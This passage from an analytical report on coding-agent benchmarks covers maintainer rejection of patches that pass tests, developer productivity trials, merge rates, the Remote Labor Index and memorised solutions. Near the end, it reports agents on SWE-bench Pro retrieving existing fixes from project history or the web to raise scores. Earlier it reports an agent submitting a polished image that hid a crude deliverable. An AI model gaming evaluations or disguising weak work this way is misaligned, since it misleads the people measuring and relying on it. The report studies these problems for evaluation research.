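The maintainers also reviewed 47 reference patches, the human changes that the projects had merged years before. They accepted only 32 (68%). They rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to a mergeable change, so most of the rejected patches were close. Reviewers differ on the final details, and a project's standards can change.

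### Adjusting for strict reviewers

Maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches that their own projects had merged, so an agent's raw acceptance rate makes it look worse than it is. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%, meaning that maintainers accepted its patches half as often as the human ones. The automated scores need no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

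Approximate averages for the five models, worked out from METR's counts and the gaps it reports, show the effect:

| | Automated tests | Maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' success rate | 56% | 21% |
| Success rate of the human patches | 100% | 68% |
| Agents' rate as a share of the human rate | 56% | 31% |

The agents passed the tests on about 56 of every 100 tasks, and maintainers accepted their patches on about 21, or 31 after the adjustment. METR puts the gap at 34.9 percentage points before the adjustment (standard error 2.2) and 24.2 points after it (standard error 2.7). METR's summary that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches is based on the adjusted figures. Without the adjustment, the share is closer to two-thirds.

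The 24.2-point gap is less certain than its standard error suggests, because METR calculated it as if the 68% acceptance rate for human patches were exact. That rate comes from 47 patches, so its 95% interval is about 13 points each way. If the true rate were 55%, the agents' adjusted acceptance rate would be 38% and the gap 18 points; if it were 81%, the gap would be 30 points. Some maintainers may also have recognized human patches that were already in their projects and accepted them more readily, which would make the agents look worse. These problems seem unlikely to remove the gap, but the data don't support an estimate much more precise than "roughly half".

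To check whether the maintainers were mostly objecting to details, METR also counted a patch as successful if the maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to a mergeable change. About 85% of the human patches met this lower standard, but the agents' adjusted scores were still roughly half their automated scores.

The gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had a single reviewer, so it is hard to say whether pytest has unusually high standards or just had an unusually strict reviewer.

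### Why maintainers rejected patches that passed

The maintainers could give three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it did not properly resolve the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. Stronger tests can catch the first two kinds of problem, which account for a meaningful part of the rejections. But the regrading studies in the previous section found that between a tenth and a fifth of passing patches were wrong, well below the share that maintainers rejected. Complaints about quality probably explain much of the difference, though the studies covered different agents and tasks.

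The reasons for rejection changed from one model to the next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on far more tasks than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (51 against 30), but the maintainers also found more patches that passed without resolving the issue. Opus 4 passed on 60 tasks, but acceptance hardly improved. On tasks that 3.7 Sonnet had failed, many of Opus 4's patches worked but were badly written. Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved on code quality.

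GPT-5 passed on 61 tasks, about the same as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 (63), but its code quality was substantially worse. METR also expressed the results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time:

| Model | Time horizon, automated tests | Time horizon, maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
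| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

These numbers are rough because most Verified tasks would take a person less than an hour, and METR had to extrapolate for much shorter or longer tasks. Still, GPT-5 is slightly ahead of Opus 4 in one column and behind it in the other. Anyone choosing between the two for work on a project like these would have learned little from their SWE-bench scores.

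### Whether the gap is growing

Acceptance by maintainers also rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automated scores. If this continued, each new gain on the benchmark would be worth less than the last. But the standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level, and METR calls it only suggestive.

The evidence weakens further when METR counts only the models that held the top score when they came out, which leaves out GPT-5. The difference is then 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which gives no evidence of a trend in either direction. The results also differ by project, and five models are too few to settle the question. Automated scores rose faster than acceptance for Sphinx and pytest, but acceptance rose faster for scikit-learn, by 12.1 points a year (standard error 10.0).

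### One attempt, no feedback and older models

METR does not claim that agents are incapable of passing review. Each agent had one attempt and never saw a reviewer's comments, while human contributors usually revise their work after feedback. The maintainers had no automated checks to run, although they knew the patches had passed a set of tests. The issues were old, and the study covers one benchmark and one harness, which at the time gave lower scores than the developers' own reports did.

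The choice of harness may matter a lot. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique of METR's other evaluations, argues that much of the improvement in coding agents during 2025 came from harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex rather than from better models. If that is right, a study that uses a plain harness will miss part of that improvement.

METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the rejections. This is plausible for rejections over code quality, because a user can give the agent the project's style guide, tell it to keep the change small, and pass on a reviewer's comments for a second attempt. It is less clear that prompting would help with patches that don't resolve the issue, because the agent usually treats them as correct. METR didn't test whether prompting helps with either problem. Even if prompting worked very well, the SWE-bench score would still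 be a poor guide to acceptance, because acceptance could rise a lot while the score stayed the same.

The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes Joel Becker, one of the researchers, as saying that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold gap does not last long. At that rate, the roughly sixfold gap between Sonnet 4.5's two time horizons would take 8 to 16 months to close. Newer models may therefore already do as well with maintainers as Sonnet 4.5 did on the tests. But their test scores have also risen, and the study can't show whether the gap between test results and maintainers' judgements has shrunk.

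### How often the tests failed an acceptable patch

Counting every failed patch as a rejection is unfair to the agents if the tests often fail good patches. METR checked this with the 31 failed patches, which covered 27 tasks. The maintainers would have accepted a failed patch on only one of the 27 tasks (3.7%). This appears to conflict with OpenAI's audit of Verified, which found unfair tests in more than half of the tasks it examined.

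Most of the conflict comes from how OpenAI chose its tasks. It examined only those that o3 had not solved reliably, where unfair tests are more likely, and the tasks it found with unfair tests make up about 15% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI and METR also counted different things. OpenAI's reviewers judged whether a task's tests would reject some valid solutions, while METR's maintainers judged whether the tests had rejected a valid solution from a particular agent. These counts can differ because an agent that fails an unfair test may well have got the fix wrong too.

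METR's figure is also weak evidence that false rejections are rare. The 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check rather than a random sample, and one task out of 27 is consistent with a true rate as high as 19%. The maintainers rejected a third of the merged human patches, so they probably rejected some acceptable agent patches here too.

The uncertainty affects the main result. The agents failed the tests on about 44% of tasks. If maintainers would have accepted 3.7% of the failing patches, the agents' adjusted acceptance rate would rise by only about 2 points. If they would have accepted 19%, it would rise by about 12 points, and half the gap between tests and maintainers would remain.

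### An earlier study with larger tasks

METR had made a similar, smaller comparison seven months earlier. *Research Update* (2025) describes 18 issues from two large projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The human changes averaged more than 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the March study, and took 1.3 hours on average. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the contributors' tests in 38% of its runs, with a 95% interval of ±19 percentage points.

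METR's researchers then read 15 of the patches and judged that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. Of these, all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or type problems, two had other quality problems, and one did not do what the issue asked. Each of the 15 patches had at least three of these five kinds of fault, so none would have been ready even if the researchers had overlooked missing tests, as the maintainers did in March.

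Zero out of 15 can't be fairly compared with the March result, although it sounds much worse. The researchers were not maintainers of the projects, knew they were reading an agent's work, and did not review any human patches to see how strict they were being. The tasks were also much larger, and a reviewer has more chances to find something wrong in a 500-line change.

Unlike the March results, the August study includes an estimate of how much work it would take to fix the patches. The researchers thought a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch mergeable, about a third of the time that the original authors spent. METR describes these estimates as very rough, and they cover only four patches. But they show how a patch that isn't mergeable can still be useful. A developer who gets a patch that needs 26 minutes of repair may save close to an hour, minus the time it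 takes to read the patch and work out what is wrong with it. Only a study of developers at work can show whether they save time overall.

### Developers' time with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers worked on large open-source projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. Each developer listed real issues to work on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI tools on that issue. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

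The developers completed 246 issues and reported how long each took, including any changes after review. Becker and colleagues measured the effect of AI as

average time with AI allowed / average time without AI − 1

Issues took 19% longer with AI than without it, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and even after finishing, they believed it had cut their time by 20%.

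Earlier experiments had found large gains from AI. In one, which Becker and colleagues attribute to Peng and colleagues, developers with AI finished a coding task 56% faster. But the task was to write a very simple web server that passed a set of tests the developers could see. That work is much closer to a benchmark than to maintaining a million lines of existing code.

When the trial took place, the best models resolved 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A model with a score that high could evidently still slow down an expert. METR suggests in the March study that the gap between test results and maintainers' judgements makes the slowdown slightly less surprising. A developer who accepts only clean code would have to read each patch, find its faults, and repair it or start again. However, the trial doesn't isolate that cause. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations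 and found evidence that five contributed.

The trial also has a narrow scope. These developers knew their code unusually well, which leaves less for AI to add, and their projects had very high standards. Only 44% had used Cursor before. The result doesn't apply to beginners or to people starting a new program, and Becker and colleagues warn against applying it to them.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had been in the first trial:

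| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The change from a slowdown to an apparent speed-up coincided with a steep rise in benchmark scores, as one would expect if higher scores mean more useful agents. But both later intervals include zero, and METR considers the new data unreliable. By then, many developers didn't want to work without AI, even for money, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One developer described avoiding issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

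When developers hold back the tasks on which AI helps most, the measured benefit is too small, so METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may have made the problem worse. Time was also hard to measure because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, and found it difficult to say how long the first task had taken.

Surveys avoid these problems, but they rely on people's impressions. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave lower estimates of the change in value than any other group. Respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in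 March 2025, when the first trial was under way and its developers felt faster but were slower. The survey doesn't directly contradict the trial, because it covers different people and asks about value as well as speed, but a reported threefold speed-up still deserves a lot of caution.

### What happens to agents' pull requests on GitHub

Agents now open many pull requests in public projects, where maintainers actually merge or reject them. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) covers 11,048 closed pull requests from agents in projects with at least 500 GitHub stars. Maintainers had merged 6,774 of them, or 61%.

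The 61% is about three times the raw acceptance rate in METR's March study, but it measures the combined work of people and agents. On GitHub, a person usually chooses a task that seems suitable for an agent, and may discard a bad attempt before anyone else sees it or ask for changes after a review. METR's agents had to attempt every task once, and nobody filtered or improved the results.

Differences between projects can also distort the comparison with human contributors. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) studied 349,156 pull requests that change infrastructure code, the files that describe a company's servers and networks. Some came from what they call silent agents, where a developer usually opened the pull request but the saved changes contain traces of an agent. Maintainers merged 87.4% of these pull requests and 78.9%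 of the human ones. Within the same project, however, they merged silent-agent pull requests 4.0 percentage points less often than human ones.

Both results can be true if agents do a larger share of their work than humans do in projects that merge almost everything. Suppose one project merges 95% of human pull requests and 91% of agent pull requests, while a stricter one merges 60% of human and 56% of agent pull requests. If agents send 90% of their pull requests to the lenient project and humans split theirs evenly, the overall merge rate is 87.5% for agents and 77.5% for humans. The agents are 10 points ahead overall, even though their rate is 4 points lower in each project.

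Maintainers merged pull requests that openly came from an agent 8.4 percentage points less often than human ones, even for the same type of change in the same project. Perhaps the work was poorer because no developer had tidied it up first, or some maintainers are harder on work they know came from an agent. The data can't separate these explanations. Some pull requests in the human group may also contain agents' work that left no trace.

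*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarizes a study by Watanabe and colleagues that compared pull requests by the same people in the same projects. Maintainers merged the ones made with Claude Code less often than the others. Many rejections of agents' work have little to do with whether the code is right. Another study summarized in the paper found that common reasons included unfinished reviews and duplicate pull requests, as well as failed builds and tests.

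A project's habits seem to matter more than most properties of the code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines agents' fixes for slow code and groups the projects by the share of earlier agent pull requests that they had merged:

| Share of earlier agent pull requests merged | Fixes | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| At most 40% | 165 | 33% |
| Between 40% and 90% | 521 | 57% |
| Over 90% | 255 | 84% |

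An agent could raise its merge rate considerably just by working on more welcoming projects. But some projects may have high merge rates for agents because their developers use agents well, so attitude may not explain the whole difference.

Merge rates are a poor way to check whether a new model's higher benchmark score has made it more useful. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents' merge rates fluctuated over four quarters of the projects' development without rising steadily. Agents may still have improved, because people give better models harder tasks, and the merge rate can stay flat while the value of the merged work increases. A rising merge rate could also mean that maintainers have become less careful or don't have time to review so much code.

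### Complete freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether an agent can do a whole paid job. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, developed it with Scale AI (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). It contains 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork, including product designs, architectural plans, animations, games and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

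An agent receives the client's brief and any accompanying files. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they consider the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. Individual evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, although Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as agents' work gets harder to fault.

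In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or 6 of 240 projects. These six were mostly cheap, and together made up 1.2% of the total price of all 240. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had one of the best scores on SWE-bench Verified at the time, had a rate of 2.1%. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' submissions and missing parts in 36%. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

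By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The models had improved, but the test conditions had also become more favorable. Each agent now ran in its developer's own harness on a computer with more than 30 professional programs, with up to 24 hours for each project. A second agent criticized the work until it had no further objections or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, because it costs more to run. Nobody reran the 2025 agents under these conditions, so it isn't possible to say how much of the increase came from the models.

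In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The percentages can be converted into projects and compared with the same models' scores on SWE-bench Pro, as reported at their launches:

| Model | SWE-bench Pro | Remote Labor Index | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.0% | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 81.2% | 17.9% | 43 |
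| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 41.3% | 99 |

The four models with both scores rank in the same order on both benchmarks, which is some evidence that models with higher coding scores are also better at finishing other kinds of paid work. But four models is a very small sample, and a difference of five projects could easily be chance. The size of a gain on one benchmark is also a poor guide to the size of the gain on the other. Opus 4.8 scored 10.6 points more than GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Pro and finished 5 more projects, while Fable 5 scored 10.8 points more than Opus 4.8 and finished 18 more.

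The jump to 99 of 240 projects (41.3%) is far too large to be chance, since the 95% interval is about 6 points each way. Fable 5.2 ran below its maximum effort, so a higher effort setting doesn't explain the increase. But the launch table doesn't give the budget or the harness, and the 2026 results suggest that both can affect the score.

Because people judge the results, the index avoids the main weakness of SWE-bench's grader. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing the human judges with an AI agent that opened the files and judged the work. After calibration on older models, this agent put GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, two to three times the human figures. For an architecture project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude, which a judge would notice only by opening the model. The automated judge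 ranked the models correctly overall but greatly overstated how much of their work a person would accept, much as SWE-bench's tests did in METR's study.

For software engineers, the index is less informative than its name suggests. It excludes back-end development, the server side of an application, because evaluators can't easily judge it in a web browser. It also excludes teamwork and projects that require the freelancer to talk to the client, so an agent could complete every project and still be bad at finding out what a client wants.

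Epoch AI has tried to include more of that by testing models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, where a model has to gather the context itself. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks on average. Partly finished jobs also earn marks, so this doesn't mean the models could do 65% of the work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) later reported that none of the six models tested, including the two in its title, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

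## Tests for memorised and leaked solutions

An agent can pass the hidden tests, and even satisfy a maintainer, without working out the fix itself. The project fixed the bug long ago and the fix is public, so the model may have seen it in training or the agent may find it while working on the task. The score is the same as if the agent had worked out the fix. An evaluator can block access to existing fixes before running a benchmark, but can't remove what a model has already learned.

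### Why models have probably seen the fixes

A model's training data can contain the answers to SWE-bench even if it doesn't include the benchmark itself. Developers train models on recent copies of public code, and a fix that Django merged in 2019 is probably still part of Django today. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) examined six bug-fixing benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. It found that more than 85% of the projects the benchmarks draw on appear in The Stack v2, the largest public collection of code for training models, and that more than half of the fixes remain in the projects' current code.

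Most AI companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to infer from a model's behaviour whether the data included a particular fix.

### OpenAI's probe for remembered fixes

In February 2026, OpenAI tested whether its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview had memorised the Verified tasks. GPT-5 prompted each model, using the task's ID, description, reference patch and hidden tests. It had 15 turns per task to draw out details that its own prompts hadn't revealed. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new task-specific information the response contained, from "none" to "strong". In the strong cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't leaked too much in its prompts. OpenAI's staff then manually reviewed the strong examples that they published.

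All three models reproduced details of some fixes, but the published examples aren't equally convincing:

- Gemini received only the ID of a Django task about usernames that end in a line break. It reproduced the corrected pattern for checking usernames and the line numbers of the change.
- Claude received a short description of an Astropy task. It named the right file and function and quoted a comment and several lines of code word for word. But the fix deleted those lines, so they come from the old version of Astropy, which an agent receives with the task anyway.
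- GPT-5.2 received part of the description of another Django task, which was to avoid a database query when the username is missing. It wrote the exact condition from the fix, which also covers a missing password. OpenAI describes this as the exact reference patch, but GPT-5.2 put the condition a few lines too early. Django sometimes fills in the username just after that point, so this version would reject some valid logins.

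The clearest sign of memory affecting a result came from an ordinary attempt at a task, not from the probe. In django-14725, described earlier, GPT-5.2 remembered the parameter `edit_only`. Without that memory, the model would have had little reason to choose the name that the tests require. But it could have learned the name from Django's release notes without seeing the benchmark.

### From remembering a fix to gaining points

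Recall shows that a model has seen a fix or a description of it, but not how many points of its score depend on that exposure. A model that remembers a two-line fix might have worked it out anyway. OpenAI says it found evidence that models are more likely to solve tasks they have seen, but it doesn't report how many tasks each model recalled or estimate the effect on the score.

A probe that fails to elicit a memorised fix doesn't prove much either. GPT-5 may not have generated the right question, and a model that can't recite a fix may still recognise where it belongs when given the code.

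Simple arithmetic gives an upper limit on the effect:

points gained ≤ share of tasks recalled × share of those that the model would otherwise fail

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had people reveal each Verified issue to a model one piece at a time and judge whether its answers contained details it had not been given. Every model tested showed some recall on more than 65% of tasks, and recalled part of the patch or the tests on more than 18%.

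Suppose a model remembers the patch for 18% of tasks and would have solved 70% of those without remembering. Memory then adds at most 5.4 percentage points to its score. Counting every kind of recall raises the share of tasks to 65% and the limit to 19.5 points, but this broader count includes naming the right file, which a model can sometimes infer from the issue.

It is hard to measure what share of tasks a model would fail if it hadn't seen the fixes in training, because that would require training the same model without them. Researchers have instead compared results on tasks that a model has probably seen with results on tasks that it probably hasn't.

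### Naming the file from the issue alone

Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models the name of a project and the text of an issue, but none of the code. The models had to name a file that the fix would change. On Verified, they got this right for 60% to 76% of tasks.

Some issues give the answer away. In an earlier study described in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), Reem Aleithan and colleagues checked 251 patches that an agent had written with GPT-4. In 32.67% of these cases, the issue contained the complete solution. Liang and colleagues therefore also calculated accuracy without the issues that mention a file path or an import. These are the averages for the ten models, worked out from their charts:

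| Tasks | All issues | Issues without paths or imports |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 67% | 59% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 64% | 57% |
| Newer tasks from the same projects | 50% | 39% |
| Tasks from other popular projects | 50% | 37% |

Models do much worse on newer Django issues, and although they probably know Django's layout well, that doesn't easily explain the drop. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models remember particular tasks. But the drop could have other causes, since newer issues may involve files that didn't exist when the model was trained, and people had screened the Verified issues for clarity. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because the paper's text gives 50% to 68% for the newer tasks, while its chart shows 43% to 59%.

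Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, ran a similar test with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They counted an answer as correct only if it included every file that the fix changed. The models scored 65% and 63%, respectively, on Verified tasks. Both scored 12% on BeetleBox, a dataset of bugs from other well-known projects, and between 8% and 19% on two sets of 2025 issues from the SWE-rebench benchmark.

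Much of that gap may come from the number of files in each fix. When naming one correct file is enough, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rises only from 65% to 73% on Verified, but from 12% to 43% on BeetleBox, which suggests that BeetleBox's fixes touch more files and are harder to name in full. Under this easier rule, the model does about 1.7 times as well on Verified as on BeetleBox, instead of five times, which is still a large difference between two sets of popular Python projects.

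Liang and colleagues also tested whether models could reproduce the code itself. They removed the functions that a fix had changed and asked models to rewrite them from the issue and the rest of the file. For Claude 4 Opus, 34.9% of the five-token sequences in its answers matched the real code on Verified, compared with 18.2% on newer tasks from the same projects.

In a third test, models saw only the code just before a change and had to continue it. They reproduced at least one changed passage exactly on 11.7% to 31.6% of Verified tasks. This result is harder to interpret because many Verified fixes change only a line or two, which a good model might guess, and because Liang and colleagues don't report the same test on newer tasks.

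### Familiar code in disguise

None of these tests measures the effect on the resolve rate. Chen and colleagues came closer to doing so by changing how a project looks while keeping the bug and the hidden tests the same. Their software reworded the issue and renamed the project's files, classes and functions, so that Django's `QuerySet` could become `LedgerSuite`. The software also reordered parts of the files that the fix would change and rewrote some of the code near the bug without changing what it did. The agent worked on the altered project, and the software translated the agent's changes back for grading.

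| Model | Original code | Disguised code | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 points |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 points |

Gemini attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of recall, which may be why its score dropped the most. For the other three models, new names alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by at most 2.0.

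In one Django task, an agent working on the original code searched for a familiar function name, found the right file almost at once and finished in 37 actions. With the disguised code, it took 217 actions to submit the same patch. Chen and colleagues broke down the behaviour of two models and found that more than 80% of the extra actions went into finding and understanding the code, rather than editing or testing it.

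Part of the drop could come from less helpful names, since even a programmer who had never seen Django might struggle with a database query called `LedgerSuite`. To check this, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 SWE-rebench tasks that were newer than the model. It solved 19 tasks (17.27%) both with and without the disguise.

This control is useful but weak. GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its successes on Verified, but a quarter of 19 is only four or five tasks, and chance could easily hide a loss that small. The paper also tested no other model this way.

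Even if the whole drop comes from lost familiarity, it doesn't all come from remembered fixes. A model that knows Django's code well has a real advantage when working on Django, though it won't have that advantage on a company's own code.

### Newer tasks and filtered tasks

SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live continually add recent issues so that evaluators can avoid known answers by choosing tasks from after a model's release. However, this changes the tasks as well as the model's exposure to them. In the same harness, GPT-5.4-mini scored 46.8% on Verified and 17.27% on the newer SWE-rebench tasks, a gap of 29.5 points. With the disguise, it still scored 35.6% on Verified, about 18 points more than on SWE-rebench. Unless memorisation still raises the disguised score substantially, most of the gap probably arises because the newer tasks are harder or less clearly described.

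Wu and colleagues kept Verified and removed the suspect tasks instead. Their tool, BenchChecker, first tests whether a model has trained on a project by prompting it to complete rare snippets that recur in the project's code. Every closed model they analysed appeared to have trained on all of Verified's projects. The tool then marks a task as contaminated if its fix was still in the project's code when the model's training data ended.

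For most of the ten best submissions on the leaderboard, 174 of the 500 tasks remained. The ten submissions scored between 4.1 and 8.3 percentage points lower on the remaining tasks than on the full set. But the remaining tasks are also harder, since 14% of them would take a person one to four hours, compared with 8% of the full set.

Weighting the results to match Verified's original mix of difficulty removes part of the drop. The drop shrinks from 4.1 points to 1.2 for the top submission, which used the agent TRAE, and from 8.3 points to 5.3 for the submission with the largest drop, OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet. Memorisation may not fully explain even these smaller drops, because the remaining tasks are ones whose fixes the project later removed or rewrote, and code that changes so often may be harder to repair.

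Wu and colleagues also report that scores on the longer tasks fell by more than 20% of their original value, and suggest that models rely more on memory on difficult bugs. Only 25 of those tasks remained for most submissions, so each one changes the score by four percentage points.

The effect seems to be shrinking. The overall drop went from 42.5% of the original score for models from 2023 to 5.2% for models from 2025. Early models solved few tasks, so their figures are noisy, but the direction is plausible. Stronger models can solve more of the tasks without memorised solutions, so exposure adds less to their scores.

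### A secret set of tasks

At the University of Waterloo, Kio (2024), in *SWE-bench-secret*, built a set of 457 tasks from three popular GitHub projects whose names he withheld. Researchers would submit their agents to him and get back the results without seeing the tasks. He tried a small version with two agents, both using GPT-4o:

| Agent | Public tasks | Secret tasks | Secret tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
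| SWE-agent | 18.33% | 1.72% | 1 of 58 |
| AutoCodeRover | 19.00% | 3.45% | 2 of 58 |

The difference is too large to be chance, but it isn't good evidence of memorization. Half of the 58 secret tasks dated from 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ended, and the rest from 2022 and 2023. If memory were the main reason for the higher public scores, the agents should have done better on the older secret tasks. But every secret task they solved was from 2024. With so few successes, that could be luck. The mix of projects also differed by year, as one project supplied 27 of the 29 tasks from 2024 and none of the older ones.

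Kio keeps secret which tasks it includes, so developers can't tune an agent to the benchmark. But the underlying issues and fixes are public, so a model may still have learned them in training.

### Copyleft licences as a safeguard

SWE-bench Pro takes its public tasks from code under copyleft licences, such as the GPL, to deter companies from training on it. These licences let anyone use and change a program, but require people who distribute a modified version to release it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues argue that this creates "legal barriers" to using the code to train commercial models, and that the tasks are therefore unlikely to be in the training data.

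The argument depends on what AI developers choose to do, because anyone can download the code despite its licence. A developer that considers training on copyleft code lawful has little reason to leave it out. The licence also doesn't stop people from describing a fix in a blog post or a forum. Deng and colleagues published the public tasks with their reference patches, so later models could learn the answers from the benchmark.

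OpenAI also ran its contamination probe on SWE-bench Pro. It found some cases of contamination, but they were "significantly rarer and less egregious" than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model produced a complete reference patch word for word. OpenAI recommended Pro at the time partly because of these results.

The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the licences kept Pro's code out of training data. Pro's reference patches are much longer than Verified's, which can be as short as two lines, so they are harder to reproduce in full from memory. Pro's projects may also be less widely discussed than Django. The benchmark was about five months old when OpenAI published the result, so its tasks had had little time to spread into training data. They have had more time to reach the training data of newer models.

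Scale AI's unpublished held-out tasks, which also come from open-source projects, could provide a better test. If a new model gained much more on the public set than on the held-out set, exposure to the published benchmark would be a likely reason. Both sets could still be in the training data as ordinary code, and comparing them wouldn't reveal that.

### Fixes that agents find during the test

A model that hasn't memorised a solution can still submit someone else's fix if the test environment gives it access to one. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) collected records of agents doing this on SWE-bench Pro. According to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, agents could find existing fixes in a project's history or online. CAIS blocked access to both sources in its own runs, but warned that the official test environments might still allow it.

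The official Pro environments apparently still left the fixes available to agents in September 2026. *XRepoSkill* (2026) reports this problem and tested agents on 200 Pro tasks with the routes to the fixes closed. It warns that scores from the official environments aren't directly comparable with its own.

Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, found that access to existing fixes had raised some models' scores on Pro by up to 6.9 percentage points. They also tried to reproduce 66 scores that developers had published for several coding benchmarks. In five cases, four of them on Pro, they could not reach the published score. Some developers may have run the benchmark with the fixes accessible to the models, though other differences in test conditions could also explain the gaps.

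*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compares eight models before and after closing a similar gap on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. None of the models scored higher afterwards. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. Each model had only one run under each condition, and the standard error of a single score on 300 tasks is between 2 and 3 points. Chance could therefore explain the smallest of these drops, but is unlikely to explain the largest.

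The drop in scores after closing these routes can slightly overstate how much agents gained from finding answers, because a strict evaluator may also block things programmers often use, such as a project's earlier history and documentation. *XRepoSkill* gave agents no access to any project history or the internet. *Claw-SWE-Bench* let agents keep the history from before the task's starting point, so its results are a cleaner measure of the leak's effect.

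The effect varies between models, so it can change rankings as well as scores. An agent that searches more widely is more likely to find an existing fix, and a lead of a few points on Pro may reflect that habit rather than better programming. CAIS cautions that its own measures for closing the known routes may be incomplete, because more capable models may find other ways around them.

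## Rerunning the same model under different conditions

An evaluator can change an agent's score by blocking its access to existing fixes, but also through the choice of harness, turn and spending limits, hardware and number of runs. To measure the effects of these choices, researchers rerun the benchmark with the same model and tasks under different conditions.

### Looser limits and the rise from 23.3% to 80.3%

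Deng and colleagues first tested models on SWE-bench Pro in SWE-agent, an open-source harness, and stopped each attempt after 50 turns or $2 of spending. In October 2025, Deng and colleagues acknowledged that these limits held the models back, and announced new runs with up to 250 turns and no spending limit. The difference was large:

| Model | 50 turns, $2 | 250 turns, no spending limit |
|---|---|---|
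| GPT-5, medium effort | 23.3% | – |
| GPT-5, high effort | 25.9% | 41.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 42.7% |

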